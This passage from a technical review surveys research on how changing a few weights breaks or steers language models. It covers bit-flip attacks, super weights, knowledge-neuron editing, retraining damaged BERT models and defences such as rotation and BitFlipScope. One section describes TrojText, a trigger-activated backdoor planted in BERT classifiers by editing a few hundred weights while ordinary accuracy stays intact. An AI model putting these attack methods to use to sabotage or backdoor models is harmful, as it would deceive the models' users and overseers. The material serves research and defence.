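| | | all | 14 flips: 100% lost | 4 flips: 95% lost |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | first five | 32 flips: 100% lost | 17 flips: 100% lost |
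| | | all | 87 flips: 93% lost | 100 flips: under 90% lost |

Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights, from 78 per cent to 0, and it began repeating one sentence about helping with the solution. After 27 random flips, its accuracy was still 70 per cent, and after 100 random flips the other two models scored 80 and 92 per cent. The test had only 50 questions, but that is enough to show a collapse from 39 correct answers to none.

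The result is more surprising because Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts. The two weights belonged to different experts, in layers 1 and 3. Galil and colleagues suggest that attention spreads the corrupted vectors to other tokens, so even tokens that bypass those experts are affected.

Neither rule was best in every case. Adding the gradient helped greatly in Qwen3-4B but made a search of all layers worse in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Searching only the first five layers helped in two models and hurt in the third. An experimenter who does not know which layers to search has to try several ranges, which requires test questions even if the ranking does not.

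Galil and colleagues also flipped exponent bits, which changes a weight's size instead of its sign. One chosen exponent flip in the first five layers reduced each of the three models to 0 per cent, but a random one reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6 per cent. A collapse after an exponent flip is therefore weak evidence that a ranking rule works, because the size of the change may matter more than the choice of weight.

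### One bit within the normal range

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) avoids extreme values by requiring the changed weight to stay between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. It scores each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change a single bit flip can make within that range. This is the estimate g · δ again, with k = 1 and a separate limit for each weight.

Because the estimate can be wrong, they used it only to make a shortlist. They computed gradients on 200 examples, selected the 100 weights with the highest scores, and measured accuracy after changing each one. In the 16-bit versions of seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the worst single change reduced accuracy to 0 on both MMLU exam questions and SST-2 sentiment labels. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on MMLU and 50 per cent on SST-2, so the edited models had probably stopped giving answers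 in the required form.

These results are worst cases, since Guo and colleagues report the attack's best result from three runs, each tested on 100 examples. But they do not depend on one lucky find, because each model had between 8 and 53 different single-bit changes that were each enough to push MMLU accuracy below 25 per cent. The score is good at finding dangerous weights but far from precise, as many of the shortlisted changes did not cause such a drop on their own.

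The exceptions came from models with most weights rounded to 8-bit integers. When the search could change only the rounded weights, Gemma3-12B needed five bit flips on MMLU, and seven flips still left its SST-2 accuracy at 43 per cent. When the search also included unrounded weights, such as biases and normalisation weights, one flip was enough on both tasks. This resembles BERT's dependence on LayerNorm, although the critical bit could have been in a bias instead.

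### Weight-adjusted gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, rank weights by

WAGᵢ = −θᵢ · gᵢ

This score measures how a small relative change in a weight affects the loss. If the gradient is 2, adding 0.001 to the weight raises the loss by about 0.002, whatever the weight's size. But increasing the weight by 1 per cent raises the loss by about 0.02 if the weight is 1, and by only about 0.0002 if it is 0.01.

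Datta and colleagues prove that WAG is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to log |θᵢ|. They also prove that small relative changes to the weights raise the loss fastest when they are proportional to the WAG scores but opposite in sign. But their experiments set weights to zero, a relative change of −100 per cent. The theorems do not cover these edits, because zero is infinitely far away on the logarithmic scale.

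In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights chosen by WAG reduced scores to near zero on most of four tests of coding, maths and common sense. That is about one weight in two million, close to the share of the 48 weights in BERT-base. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B also collapsed faster when weights were chosen by WAG than by gradient or size alone. In one example, Qwen3-4B began repeating the name "Greg" from a maths problem after 8,000 weights chosen by WAG were zeroed. It still solved the problem when the same number of weights was chosen by gradient or size.

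The advantage over the gradient rule makes sense because these edits set weights to zero. Zeroing a weight hardly changes it if its value is already close to zero, even if its gradient is steep. Sun and colleagues moved each chosen weight by a set amount, so their edits did not have this problem.

However, the linear estimate behind WAG does not explain the collapse. The estimated change in loss from zeroing a weight is exactly WAGᵢ, so removing weights with high positive scores should raise the loss and removing those with the most negative scores should lower it. Both edits made the models collapse. An extreme score seems to indicate that a weight is sensitive, but not to reliably predict whether removing it will help or harm.

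The rules also select weights in different parts of a model. Most of the weights that WAG selected were in the last layers, while Galil and colleagues caused two of their three collapses most easily by changing weights in the first five layers. Together with the many critical bits that Guo and colleagues found in each model, this suggests that a model can have several small sets of weights whose loss would make it fail, rather than a single list of the most damaging weights.

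### Activation spikes and "super weights"

A weight's effect depends on what it multiplies. The second matrix of a feed-forward network computes each output coordinate as a sum of products:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ

The activation-spike rule selects the weights that produce unusually large outputs when the model runs on some text. It uses outputs because a weight's effect depends on its input as well as its size. A weight of 0.8 that multiplies an input of 500 adds 400 to the output, while a weight of 1.2 that multiplies an input of 0.1 adds only 0.12. The rule requires no correct answers and no backward pass.

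Yu and colleagues used this rule in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2025) and reported that some next-token models contain "super weights", single weights whose removal can increase perplexity by orders of magnitude. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag zeroed the published super weights in five models and confirmed the claim in all of them. In five other models, they instead zeroed the two largest weights.

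| Model | Weights zeroed | How chosen | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | activation spikes | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | activation spikes | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | activation spikes | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | activation spikes | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | activation spikes | 7.44 | infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | size | 8.92 | 8.92 |
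| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | size | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | size | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | size | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | size | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that pruning super weights does not damage all language models, but their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a large weight is not necessarily critical. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B (about 1.20) does no harm, even though they are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (about 0.83). But nobody applied the activation-spike rule to the last five models in this experiment, so they may have super weights that are not their largest weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, so the choice of rule is a likely reason their results differ.

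The weights that the activation-spike rule selects depend little on the input text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 WikiText samples through OLMo-1B, and nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every sample. The full set of positions stopped changing after about 100 samples.

Critical weights were also poor targets for training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 top-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on science questions fell from 60.7 to 25.3 per cent, about chance. Training 4,096 random weights from the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent, although they ran this control only once.

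### Rules tried on masked encoders

Most of these results come from next-token models. For masked word prediction in BERT and RoBERTa, the main evidence is Kovaleva and colleagues' LayerNorm rule, which needs only the stored weights. Unlike a ranking by size, the rule can also select unusually small weights, such as the scaling factors of coordinate 381 in BERT-base. Their test of the largest LayerNorm weights, described earlier, suggests that ranking by size alone identifies some of the damaging weights but does not capture the effect of their arrangement.

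Galil and colleagues tested targeted sign flips on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) and RoBERTa, after fine-tuning each on three classification tasks. On average over the first ten attack settings, the models lost between 70 and 83 per cent of their original accuracy. A few sign flips can therefore damage classifiers as well as models that generate text, where one wrong token can lead to more.

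The exact figures for sign flips are hard to interpret. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 started at 93.2 per cent and fell by 82.4 per cent of that value, which implies an average of about 16 per cent. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50 per cent on this two-way task, so either the sign flips reversed many answers or the scoring counted invalid outputs as errors. Zeroing the 48 outlier weights left BERT-base at about 72 per cent on the same task. The sign-flip experiments measured only classification, so they do not show whether the same edits would make an encoder predict implausible words for masked positions.

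## Can a few weights change one prediction and leave the others alone?

Changing one prediction requires an edit that makes the model predict a chosen word in a chosen gap and leaves every other prediction the same. This is harder than breaking the model, because many different edits can raise the loss. In the main study of such targeted edits on masked word prediction, changing about 3,000 of BERT's weights per fact made the wanted word the top prediction about a third of the time. Edits to BERT classifiers succeed more often, but those models choose among only a few labels.

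### Two losses and a limit

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, write steering as a single minimisation problem. For an edit δ to the weights θ, and leaving out an optional change to the input, the problem is

minimise λ₁ · L₁(θ + δ) + λ₂ · L₂(θ + δ), with at most k bits flipped

The loss L₁ is low when the model gives the wanted answer on the chosen input. L₂ is the cross-entropy loss on a sample of other inputs, so it is low when the model still answers those correctly. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each loss counts.

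Both losses are necessary. Minimizing L₁ alone could give "senate" such a large output bias that the model predicts it in every gap. Minimizing L₂ alone could leave the weights unchanged, so the model wouldn't produce the wanted answer.

Instead of setting a hard cap k on the number of changed weights, a researcher could add a penalty on that number (the L₀ count), λ₃ · ‖δ‖₀. The search would then change another weight only if doing so lowered the rest of the sum by more than λ₃. The count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient, and in practice a smooth approximation has to replace it.

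Bai and colleagues needed an average of 7.37 bit flips to make an image classifier with 8-bit weights assign one chosen image to a chosen wrong class. They succeeded every time, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.09 per cent.

Whether such a selective edit exists in a language model depends on what the edited weights multiply. Leaving out its bias, a feed-forward network's output at one position is

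output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, one of the 3,072 intermediate numbers in each layer of BERT-base. The vector vᵢ holds the 768 weights that connect this neuron to the output. Adding Δ to vᵢ changes the output by aᵢΔ. If the neuron is active in "She poured the tea into a ___" and close to zero elsewhere, the edit changes the prediction for that blank and almost nothing else. Edits to the 48 LayerNorm weights in BERT-base can't be this selective, because those weights act on every token of every text.

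### What counts as leaving the rest alone

The loss L₂ rewards correct answers, so it may not reflect changes among answers that were already wrong. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) compared the edited model with the original instead. They trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, which takes an input and its new answer and produces a change to the model's weights. During training, they limited the KL divergence between the edited and original models' outputs on other inputs.

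They tested the method on a BERT-base model fine-tuned to label claims as true or false. The table compares the method with a version that limited the L₂ norm of the weight change and with ordinary training on the single claim. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Chosen label changed | Other labels kept | Label also changed for rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowledgeEditor, limit on outputs | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 |
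| KnowledgeEditor, limit on weight change | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.0 |
| Ordinary training, all layers | 100 | 87.0 | 95.6 |
| Ordinary training, first layer only | 100 | 99.4 | 42.2 |

Limiting the size of the weight change did not protect the other predictions. The model kept only 45.1 per cent of them, and since there are two labels, the rest flipped to the opposite one. Its high score on rewordings is unimpressive because it changed most labels anyway.

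Training only the first layer left nearly all other labels unchanged but changed the label for fewer than half of the rewordings, so the model had mostly learned a response to one sentence. Adding rewordings to KnowledgeEditor's training raised its score on them to 95 per cent while barely worsening its results on the other two measures.

A good edit has to change the model's predictions for some inputs and not others, and the experimenter decides which. KnowledgeEditor's edits are selective about which predictions they change, but they are not limited to a few weights, because the method can change any weight in the model.

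### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, changed far fewer weights. (They are a different group from the Dai and colleagues who wrote *Breach in the Shield*.) They looked for individual neurons in BERT-base-cased that help it complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", then edited the weights vᵢ of those neurons.

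To find the neurons, they gave each one an attribution score:

Attr(i) = āᵢ · ∫₀¹ P′(α · āᵢ) dα

Here āᵢ is the neuron's normal activation, P(a) is the probability of the correct word when the experimenter sets the activation to a, and P′ is the rate of change of P with respect to a. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Since only one neuron varies in this formula, the exact integral equals P(āᵢ) − P(0), which is how much the correct word's probability falls when the neuron is switched off. The gradient at the normal activation could miss this fall, because it is close to zero if the neuron's effect has levelled off at that activation.

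A high score can also come from a neuron that responds to the wording or grammar of one prompt. To filter these out, the experimenters wrote each fact in about nine ways on average. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those that recurred in most of the wordings. They first set this threshold at 70 per cent of the wordings, then adjusted it until each fact had between two and five neurons on average.

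The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact. This number is small partly because the procedure would have adjusted its threshold if it had found 40. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, share an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations. Most of the neurons are in the top layers.

The neurons also respond somewhat to meaning. The two neurons for the fact about Dublin had an average activation of 6.4 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland. Their average was 1.3 on a sentence that recommends Dublin to tourists and names both places but doesn't say Dublin is the capital.

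Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the correct word's probability by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing a neuron's activation aᵢ has the same effect as zeroing the 768 weights in vᵢ, because either change makes the product aᵢvᵢ zero. But a 29 per cent fall would lower a probability of 0.60 only to 0.43, which often leaves the same word as the most likely prediction.

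### How often the fact changes

To replace one answer with another, Dai and colleagues edited the weights of about four neurons per fact:

new vᵢ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

The vectors t and t′ are the word embeddings of the old and new answers, for example "Dublin" and another city. The output head scores tokens with these same embeddings, so moving the vector towards t′ tends to raise the new answer's score. The later layers and the head's matrix W_FC change this effect, but most of the edited neurons are near the top, where few layers remain.

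Four neurons have 3,072 such weights, which is about 0.003 per cent of the model but 64 times the number changed in the edit that ruins BERT-base's predictions. The experimenters also skipped neurons shared by 10 per cent or more of the facts about the same relation, to limit side effects.

They tried ten facts for each of 34 relations.

| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer no longer on top | 48.5% | 4.7% |
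| New answer on top | 34.4% | 0.0% |

The old answer remained the top prediction for about half of the facts. For another 14 per cent, a word that the experimenters had not chosen replaced it. The random control changes the same number of neurons in the same way, so the difference in results must come from the choice of neurons. The result doesn't set an upper limit on what editing can achieve, because the formula uses fixed multiples of two embeddings instead of searching for the best change.

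Dai and colleagues report that their edit did little harm to predictions of other facts, as measured by the rise in perplexity. Some harm seems hard to avoid, because the same edit to random neurons raised perplexity by 10.1 on facts about the same relation and by 4.3 on facts about other relations.

They also tried to erase whole relations. For each relation, they zeroed the 15,360 weights of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts.

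| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Place of work | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The edits were selective, but "erasing" overstates their effect. A rise in perplexity from 28 to 38.3 means that the typical probability of the correct answer fell from 3.6 to 2.6 per cent. For birthplaces and occupations, the model gave the correct answer a very low probability even before the edits.

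### Removing chosen facts from GPT-2

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) used an optimiser to choose which weights to remove from GPT-2 models. They worked with small sets of related facts, such as "a house is a building".

Their search gives every weight a learned number that determines whether to keep or remove it. It then minimises a sum of four terms:

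- The first is low when the edited model is close to uniform guessing on the chosen facts.
- Two more are KL divergences from the original model, one on other facts and one on ordinary text.
- The last approximates the share of weights removed, using a smooth function of the learned numbers. It is a true penalty, unlike the cap in the bit-flip attack.

The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2, averaged over seven sets of facts. The first row gives the perplexity of the intact model, and the other rows give the change in perplexity.

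| Removed from the upper half of the model | Chosen facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| 1.4% of weights, chosen by the search | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4% of weights, at random | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| 4.7% of weights as whole neurons, chosen by the search | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| 4.7% of weights as whole neurons, at random | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

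Editing the selected weights has a far more specific effect than editing random ones, with more damage to the chosen facts and less to everything else. But the edits are sparse only in comparison with the whole model, since they change 1.4 per cent of the matrices in six layers, or about 600,000 weights, for sets of only 11 to 19 facts.

Removing whole neurons was less precise. It harmed predictions of other facts more than removing random neurons did, perhaps because one neuron contributes to several unrelated predictions. Bayazit and colleagues did not test masked language models, but if BERT is similar, edits to whole neurons may be too coarse to change one fact without affecting others.

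They also showed how much the protective terms matter by leaving them out. Without the term for other facts, perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the chosen facts and also by about 1,700 on other facts, because the search had found a way to suppress facts in general.

### Does the model store a fact in one place?

The attribution method that linked the capital of Ireland to two neurons in BERT also links grammar to individual neurons, so these results may not mean that BERT stores the fact there. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested that idea by applying the method to sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" fits and "that" does not. In BERT, they traced the singular words "this" and "that" to one shared neuron and the plural words "these" and "those" to another.

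Grammatical number is a pattern that applies to thousands of nouns, not a fact about the world. If the method finds two neurons for it just as easily, finding a few neurons for Dublin doesn't show that they hold a fact. The Dublin neurons may only make certain words more likely in certain contexts, which Niu and colleagues call "token expression patterns". They also found that switching off the neurons mostly shifted probabilities and had a limited effect on the top prediction, which fits the modest changes in the original study.

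They also argue that if an edit has changed a fact, related predictions should change too. A model that now gives Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of ___" with "Canada". They found that ROME, a method that rewrites facts by editing one feed-forward matrix, fails this test. It also fails when a synonym replaces a key word, such as "tooth pain" for "toothache". These failures show that the edit changed something narrower than the fact, although people also recall some facts more easily in one direction than the other.

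In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) questioned whether a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact. They studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a next-token model with 6 billion weights. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name in the prompt, restored the original activations in a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then used ROME to rewrite the fact in different layers.

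In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, editing success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with measurements of where the model stores the fact. The correlation should be positive if editing works best where the fact is stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the location measurements raised this to 94.8 per cent. Most of that variation probably comes from the last layer, because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every other tested layer. Since edits succeed in almost every layer, a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

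The GPT-2 results support the same conclusion. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated their search for the same facts from different random starting points, the three selected sets of weights overlapped by only 3 to 4 per cent. Removing any one of these sets raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 379 on average. Removing only the weights common to all three raised it by 7.9, and removing all three sets together raised it by 1,984. The model seems to have several partly separate ways of producing the same answer.

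KnowledgeEditor's weight changes were also concentrated in a small part of the model, although its training did not encourage sparsity. But they were mainly in the query and key matrices of attention, especially in the bottom layers, whereas BERT's knowledge neurons are in feed-forward networks near the top. De Cao and colleagues observed this in a BART model that answered questions, so the difference could be due to the model or the task. The weights identified may also depend on how each method edits the model.

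BERT may still store some facts in a few neurons, and the strongest evidence against this comes from next-token models. The random control still shows that the neurons found in BERT affect the chosen facts much more than other neurons do. This effect is enough to steer predictions, though it is little evidence about where the facts are stored.

### One false example and its relatives

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) measure the side effects of an edit by training a model on a single false example and recording which other predictions change. To illustrate, they train the model to prefer "glam" to "duck" in the sentence "A ___ quacks". If the model represents "duck" the bird separately from the food and the action of ducking, the error should spread mainly to other sentences about the bird.

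The training loss is

log p(duck | sentence) − log p(glam | sentence)

which falls as "glam" gains on "duck". Training usually takes one to five steps. The experimenters then compare the probabilities before training (p) and after it (p̃) in another sentence where "duck" belongs:

R = log [ (p̃(glam) / p(glam)) · (p(duck) / p̃(duck)) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "duck" falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in the second sentence and "glam" rises from 0.0001 to 0.004. The odds of "glam" against "duck" are then 50 times as high, so R is log 50, or about 3.9. Yet "duck" is still the top prediction by a wide margin. R can therefore detect side effects that the flip rate misses.

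The experiment on word meanings used 20 nouns with two to five senses each, such as "apple" and "square", and 100 sentences per noun. Rozner and Shain trained on one sentence at a time, always with "glam" as the false word, and measured R in the other sentences. A second experiment used 98 sentences with words ending in -er, which were either nouns made from verbs ("teacher") or comparatives ("taller"). The false word was the same word without -er, such as "tall" for "taller".

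They summarised the results as a clustering score, which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen pair of sentences from the same group influence each other more than a pair from different groups. A score of 0.5 means no grouping and 1 means perfect grouping. GPT-BERT, in the last row, was trained on much less text.

| Model | Word senses, trained | Word senses, untrained | -er words, trained | -er words, untrained |
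|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.829 | 0.556 | 0.837 | 0.529 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.857 | 0.537 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.811 | 0.502 | 0.867 | 0.514 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.889 | 0.518 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.692 | 0.563 | 0.737 | 0.537 |

Models with random starting weights score close to chance, so the grouping must come from training. The score measures only where the error spreads. For the -er words, Rozner and Shain also measured how strongly it spreads in RoBERTa-large. Within a group, the average R was 1.73, which multiplies the odds of the false word by about 5.6. Between groups it was 0.003, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. Training the model to write "tall" for "taller" in one sentence therefore makes the same kind of error more likely with other comparatives, but not with words like "teacher".

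These updates are small but not sparse. All of the model's weights could change, and Adam, the optimiser, moves nearly every weight that has a gradient by a similar small amount in its first step. The results therefore don't show that an edit to a few dozen weights would spread in the same way. The product aᵢΔ suggests that it might, because a neuron that is active for one comparative is probably active for others too. Repeating the experiment with updates to a few selected weights would test this.

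The results suggest that average performance on ordinary text is weak evidence that an edit is selective. In a related experiment on sentence structure, training Pythia 1.4B, a next-token model, on one false example raised its perplexity only from 23.58 to 23.60 but clearly changed its predictions in related constructions. Random text contains few sentences closely related to the edited one. To find the side effects, the sample used for L₂ has to include sentences that the model treats as similar, such as those that use the same word in the same sense.

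### Errors that appear only with a trigger

An attacker may want a model to behave normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, a feature chosen in advance. *TrojText* (Lou, Liu and Feng, 2023) produced this behaviour in BERT models fine-tuned to classify text. The researchers report in their summary that, on AG's News, a set of news items in four categories, the edited model assigned 98.35 per cent of test sentences to the attacker's chosen category. Their detailed results for sentences with the trigger differ slightly from this figure and vary with the number of weights changed.

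| | Unedited | 500 weights changed | 252 weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the trigger assigned to the chosen category | 28.49% | 98.45% | 97.57% |
| Accuracy on ordinary sentences | 93.00% | 92.28% | 90.41% |

Changing 500 weights lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences by less than one percentage point, so a user who checked only accuracy could easily miss the edit. Changing 252 weights, about one in 440,000, was nearly as effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary sentences more. Lou and colleagues obtained similar success rates on two other tasks. The result on one of them, detecting offensive language, is less impressive than it looks because the unedited model already put 79 per cent of the sentences with the trigger in the chosen class.

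These edits change far fewer weights than the knowledge-neuron edits and succeed almost three times as often, but their task is easier. They only have to push a four-label classifier towards the same label whenever the trigger is present, while an edit to a masked language model has to make the model rank one word above about 30,000 others. Lou and colleagues also optimised their edits for both goals, whereas the knowledge-neuron study used a fixed formula. A similar search on BERT's masked-word predictions, with a tight limit on the number of weights changed, would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

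## Can a damaged masked model recover or be protected?

Fine-tuning can restore most of a damaged BERT's accuracy on easy classification tasks, even when the damage covers millions of weights. The main study of this recovery did not test word prediction. Defences against weight edits exist, but their developers tested them on next-token models and image classifiers. Most of the protection would not extend to the 48 LayerNorm weights in BERT-base.

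### Retraining a model with random layers

In *Healing Powers of BERT*, Han, Zhang and Simion (2024) did far more damage than a sparse edit does. They returned whole layers of a trained model to an untrained state by setting every LayerNorm scaling factor to one, every bias to zero and all other weights to random numbers. They did this to a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the layers, starting at either the bottom (nearest the input) or the top. In BERT-base, a quarter of the layers means three layers, with about 21 million weights. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole model for ten passes through each task's training data.

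In SST-2 and IMDB, the model classifies film reviews by sentiment, and in Emotion it classifies texts by the feeling they express. In the other three tasks, it classifies news items, encyclopaedia entries and financial tweets by topic. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task (number of labels) | Undamaged BERT-base | Bottom 3 layers random | Top 3 random | Bottom 6 random | Top 6 random | All 12 random |
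|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 92.1 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 75.2 |
| IMDB (2) | 82.4 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 76.9 | 80.9 | 76.1 |
| AG News (4) | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 90.4 |
| Emotion (6) | 93.0 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 88.1 |
| DBPedia (14) | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 94.1 |
| Financial tweets (20) | 89.4 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 | 76.0 |

Randomizing the bottom layers of BERT-base lowered its score more than randomizing the top layers in 17 of 18 comparisons, including those with nine random layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the lower layers capture basic features of language. Random bottom layers also scramble the input to every trained layer above them, whereas random top layers still receive intact vectors.

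More damage usually lowered the score, but the decline was uneven. On SST-2, randomizing the bottom three layers lowered it by 2 points. Randomizing the next three as well lowered it by another 7, the three after that by 1, and the last three by 7.

Han and colleagues conclude that damaged models generally cannot recover fully, but their results include exceptions. For example, a BERT-large with six random top layers scored 93.4 on Emotion, while the undamaged model scored 92.4. They kept the best result from ten passes and three learning rates, so a difference of a point or less is weak evidence that one model is better.

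BERT-large scored only 17.0 on Emotion with 6 or 12 random bottom layers, but 90.0 with 18. The low-scoring runs probably failed to train properly, since extra damage should not make recovery easier. When the classifier used the average of the token vectors instead of the start symbol's vector, the models with 6 and 12 random layers scored 92.7 and 90.2.

### From labels back to words

Some of these tasks need little pretraining, as the last column of the table shows. Even when all twelve layers start with random weights, BERT-base scores 94.1 after fine-tuning at sorting DBPedia entries into 14 categories. A high score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the damaged layers have regained what they lost.

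Comparing each loss with the advantage from pretraining shows how serious it is. On IMDB, the undamaged model beat the fully random one by only 6.3 points, so the 5.5 points lost with six random bottom layers were 87 per cent of that advantage. On MRPC, the paraphrase task, three random bottom layers lowered the score from 76.4 to 64.7, compared with 60.7 for the fully random model.

Word prediction requires much more from a model than classification does. The classifiers don't use BERT's output head, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to keep ranking "cup" above "senate". The labels also carry little information. AG News has 48,000 training texts and four categories, so its labels hold at most two bits each, or under 100,000 bits in total. That is enough to teach a model to separate four topics, but not to restore tens of millions of random weights to their former values. An experimenter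 could test word prediction directly by reattaching the original output head and measuring the loss on masked text.

Experiments that retrain a damaged model on masked words give better evidence about recovery than classification tests do. In Chen and colleagues' pruning experiments, this retraining restored nearly all of BERT's accuracy on masked words after the smallest weights were removed, but not after the same number of random weights were removed. The evidence for the 48 outlier weights comes from classification, where Kovaleva and colleagues found only small losses when they fine-tuned the model after the edit.

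### Spreading an outlier over many coordinates

Liu and Chen designed their defence, Rotated Robustness, to deal with very large coordinates like the one behind OPT-125M's rare collapses. An error ΔW in a weight that multiplies the coordinate xⱼ changes the output by xⱼΔW, so the defence makes xⱼ smaller by spreading its content over many coordinates, and adjusts the weights to match:

Y = XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

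X holds the token vectors, W is a weight matrix, and Q is a rotation, so QQᵀ is the identity matrix. An engineer multiplies the weights by Qᵀ once, in advance, and the software multiplies the vectors by Q each time the model runs. Apart from rounding, the outputs stay the same.

Liu and Chen build Q from a step that mixes two coordinates:

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Each further round of mixing spreads a value over twice as many coordinates and divides its size by √2. After nine rounds, OPT-125M's outlier of about 6 would add about 0.27 to each of 512 coordinates. The software first runs the model on sample text, then applies the most rounds to the coordinates with the largest values.

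One study tested rotation as a protection for eight next-token models with 8-bit weights. In one experiment, a gradient-based search chose bits to flip one at a time. Without rotation, every model passed a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M reached that threshold at 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B at 99, while the other six models stayed below it for all 100 flips.

Liu and Chen's method depends heavily on which coordinates it mixes. When they kept the same amount of mixing in Llama-2-7B but chose the coordinates at random, perplexity after 100 flips was about 181,000 instead of 5.3. QuaRot, an existing rotation method for compressing models, did about as well as their method in five of the eight models, and theirs was clearly better only in the three smallest.

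Protection added 5 to 14 per cent to the time needed to process a text, and less than 0.6 per cent to storage. OPT-125M, the model closest in size to BERT-base, slowed the most.

The defence does not cover embeddings, the scale factors of the 8-bit format or its own stored settings. It also leaves out LayerNorm, because scaling each coordinate by its own factor and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. If an edit to BERT's LayerNorm changes the vectors from X to X′, the protected layer in the formula above computes (X′Q)(QᵀW) = X′W, the same result as the unprotected layer. The rotation therefore gives no protection against the 48-weight edit.

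### Finding the changed weights

A defender can also look for damage after it happens. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes one method for defenders who have a clean copy of the model and another for those who don't.

When a clean copy of the model is available, the software runs the damaged and clean models on the same text and finds the first layer where their vectors differ by more than rounding would explain. It then checks whether the error arose in attention or the feed-forward network, uses checksums to find the altered matrix, and compares that matrix with the clean version weight by weight. Copying back the clean weights restored full accuracy in every case.

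Without a clean copy, the software strengthens or weakens one layer at a time:

output = h + α · F(h)

The test multiplies F(h), what a layer adds to its input h, by a factor α that ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. Changing α barely affects the loss in a healthy layer, but in a damaged layer the loss rises sharply when α is above one and falls when it is below one. The software flags layers whose total response is far above the median, then sets their α to zero to remove their contribution.

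Karamat and colleagues tested two Llama models, usually flipping one damaging bit at a time. The method found the layer containing the flipped bit in all eight single-flip cases, without using a clean copy of the model.

| Accuracy on MMLU exam questions | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bit flip | 61% | 69% |
| After the bit flip | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| After removing the damaged layer's contribution | 51% | 56% |

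The search takes 256 runs of the test set for 32 layers, or 64 with only two values of α. When no clean copy is available, the repaired model is also 10 to 13 points less accurate than the undamaged model.

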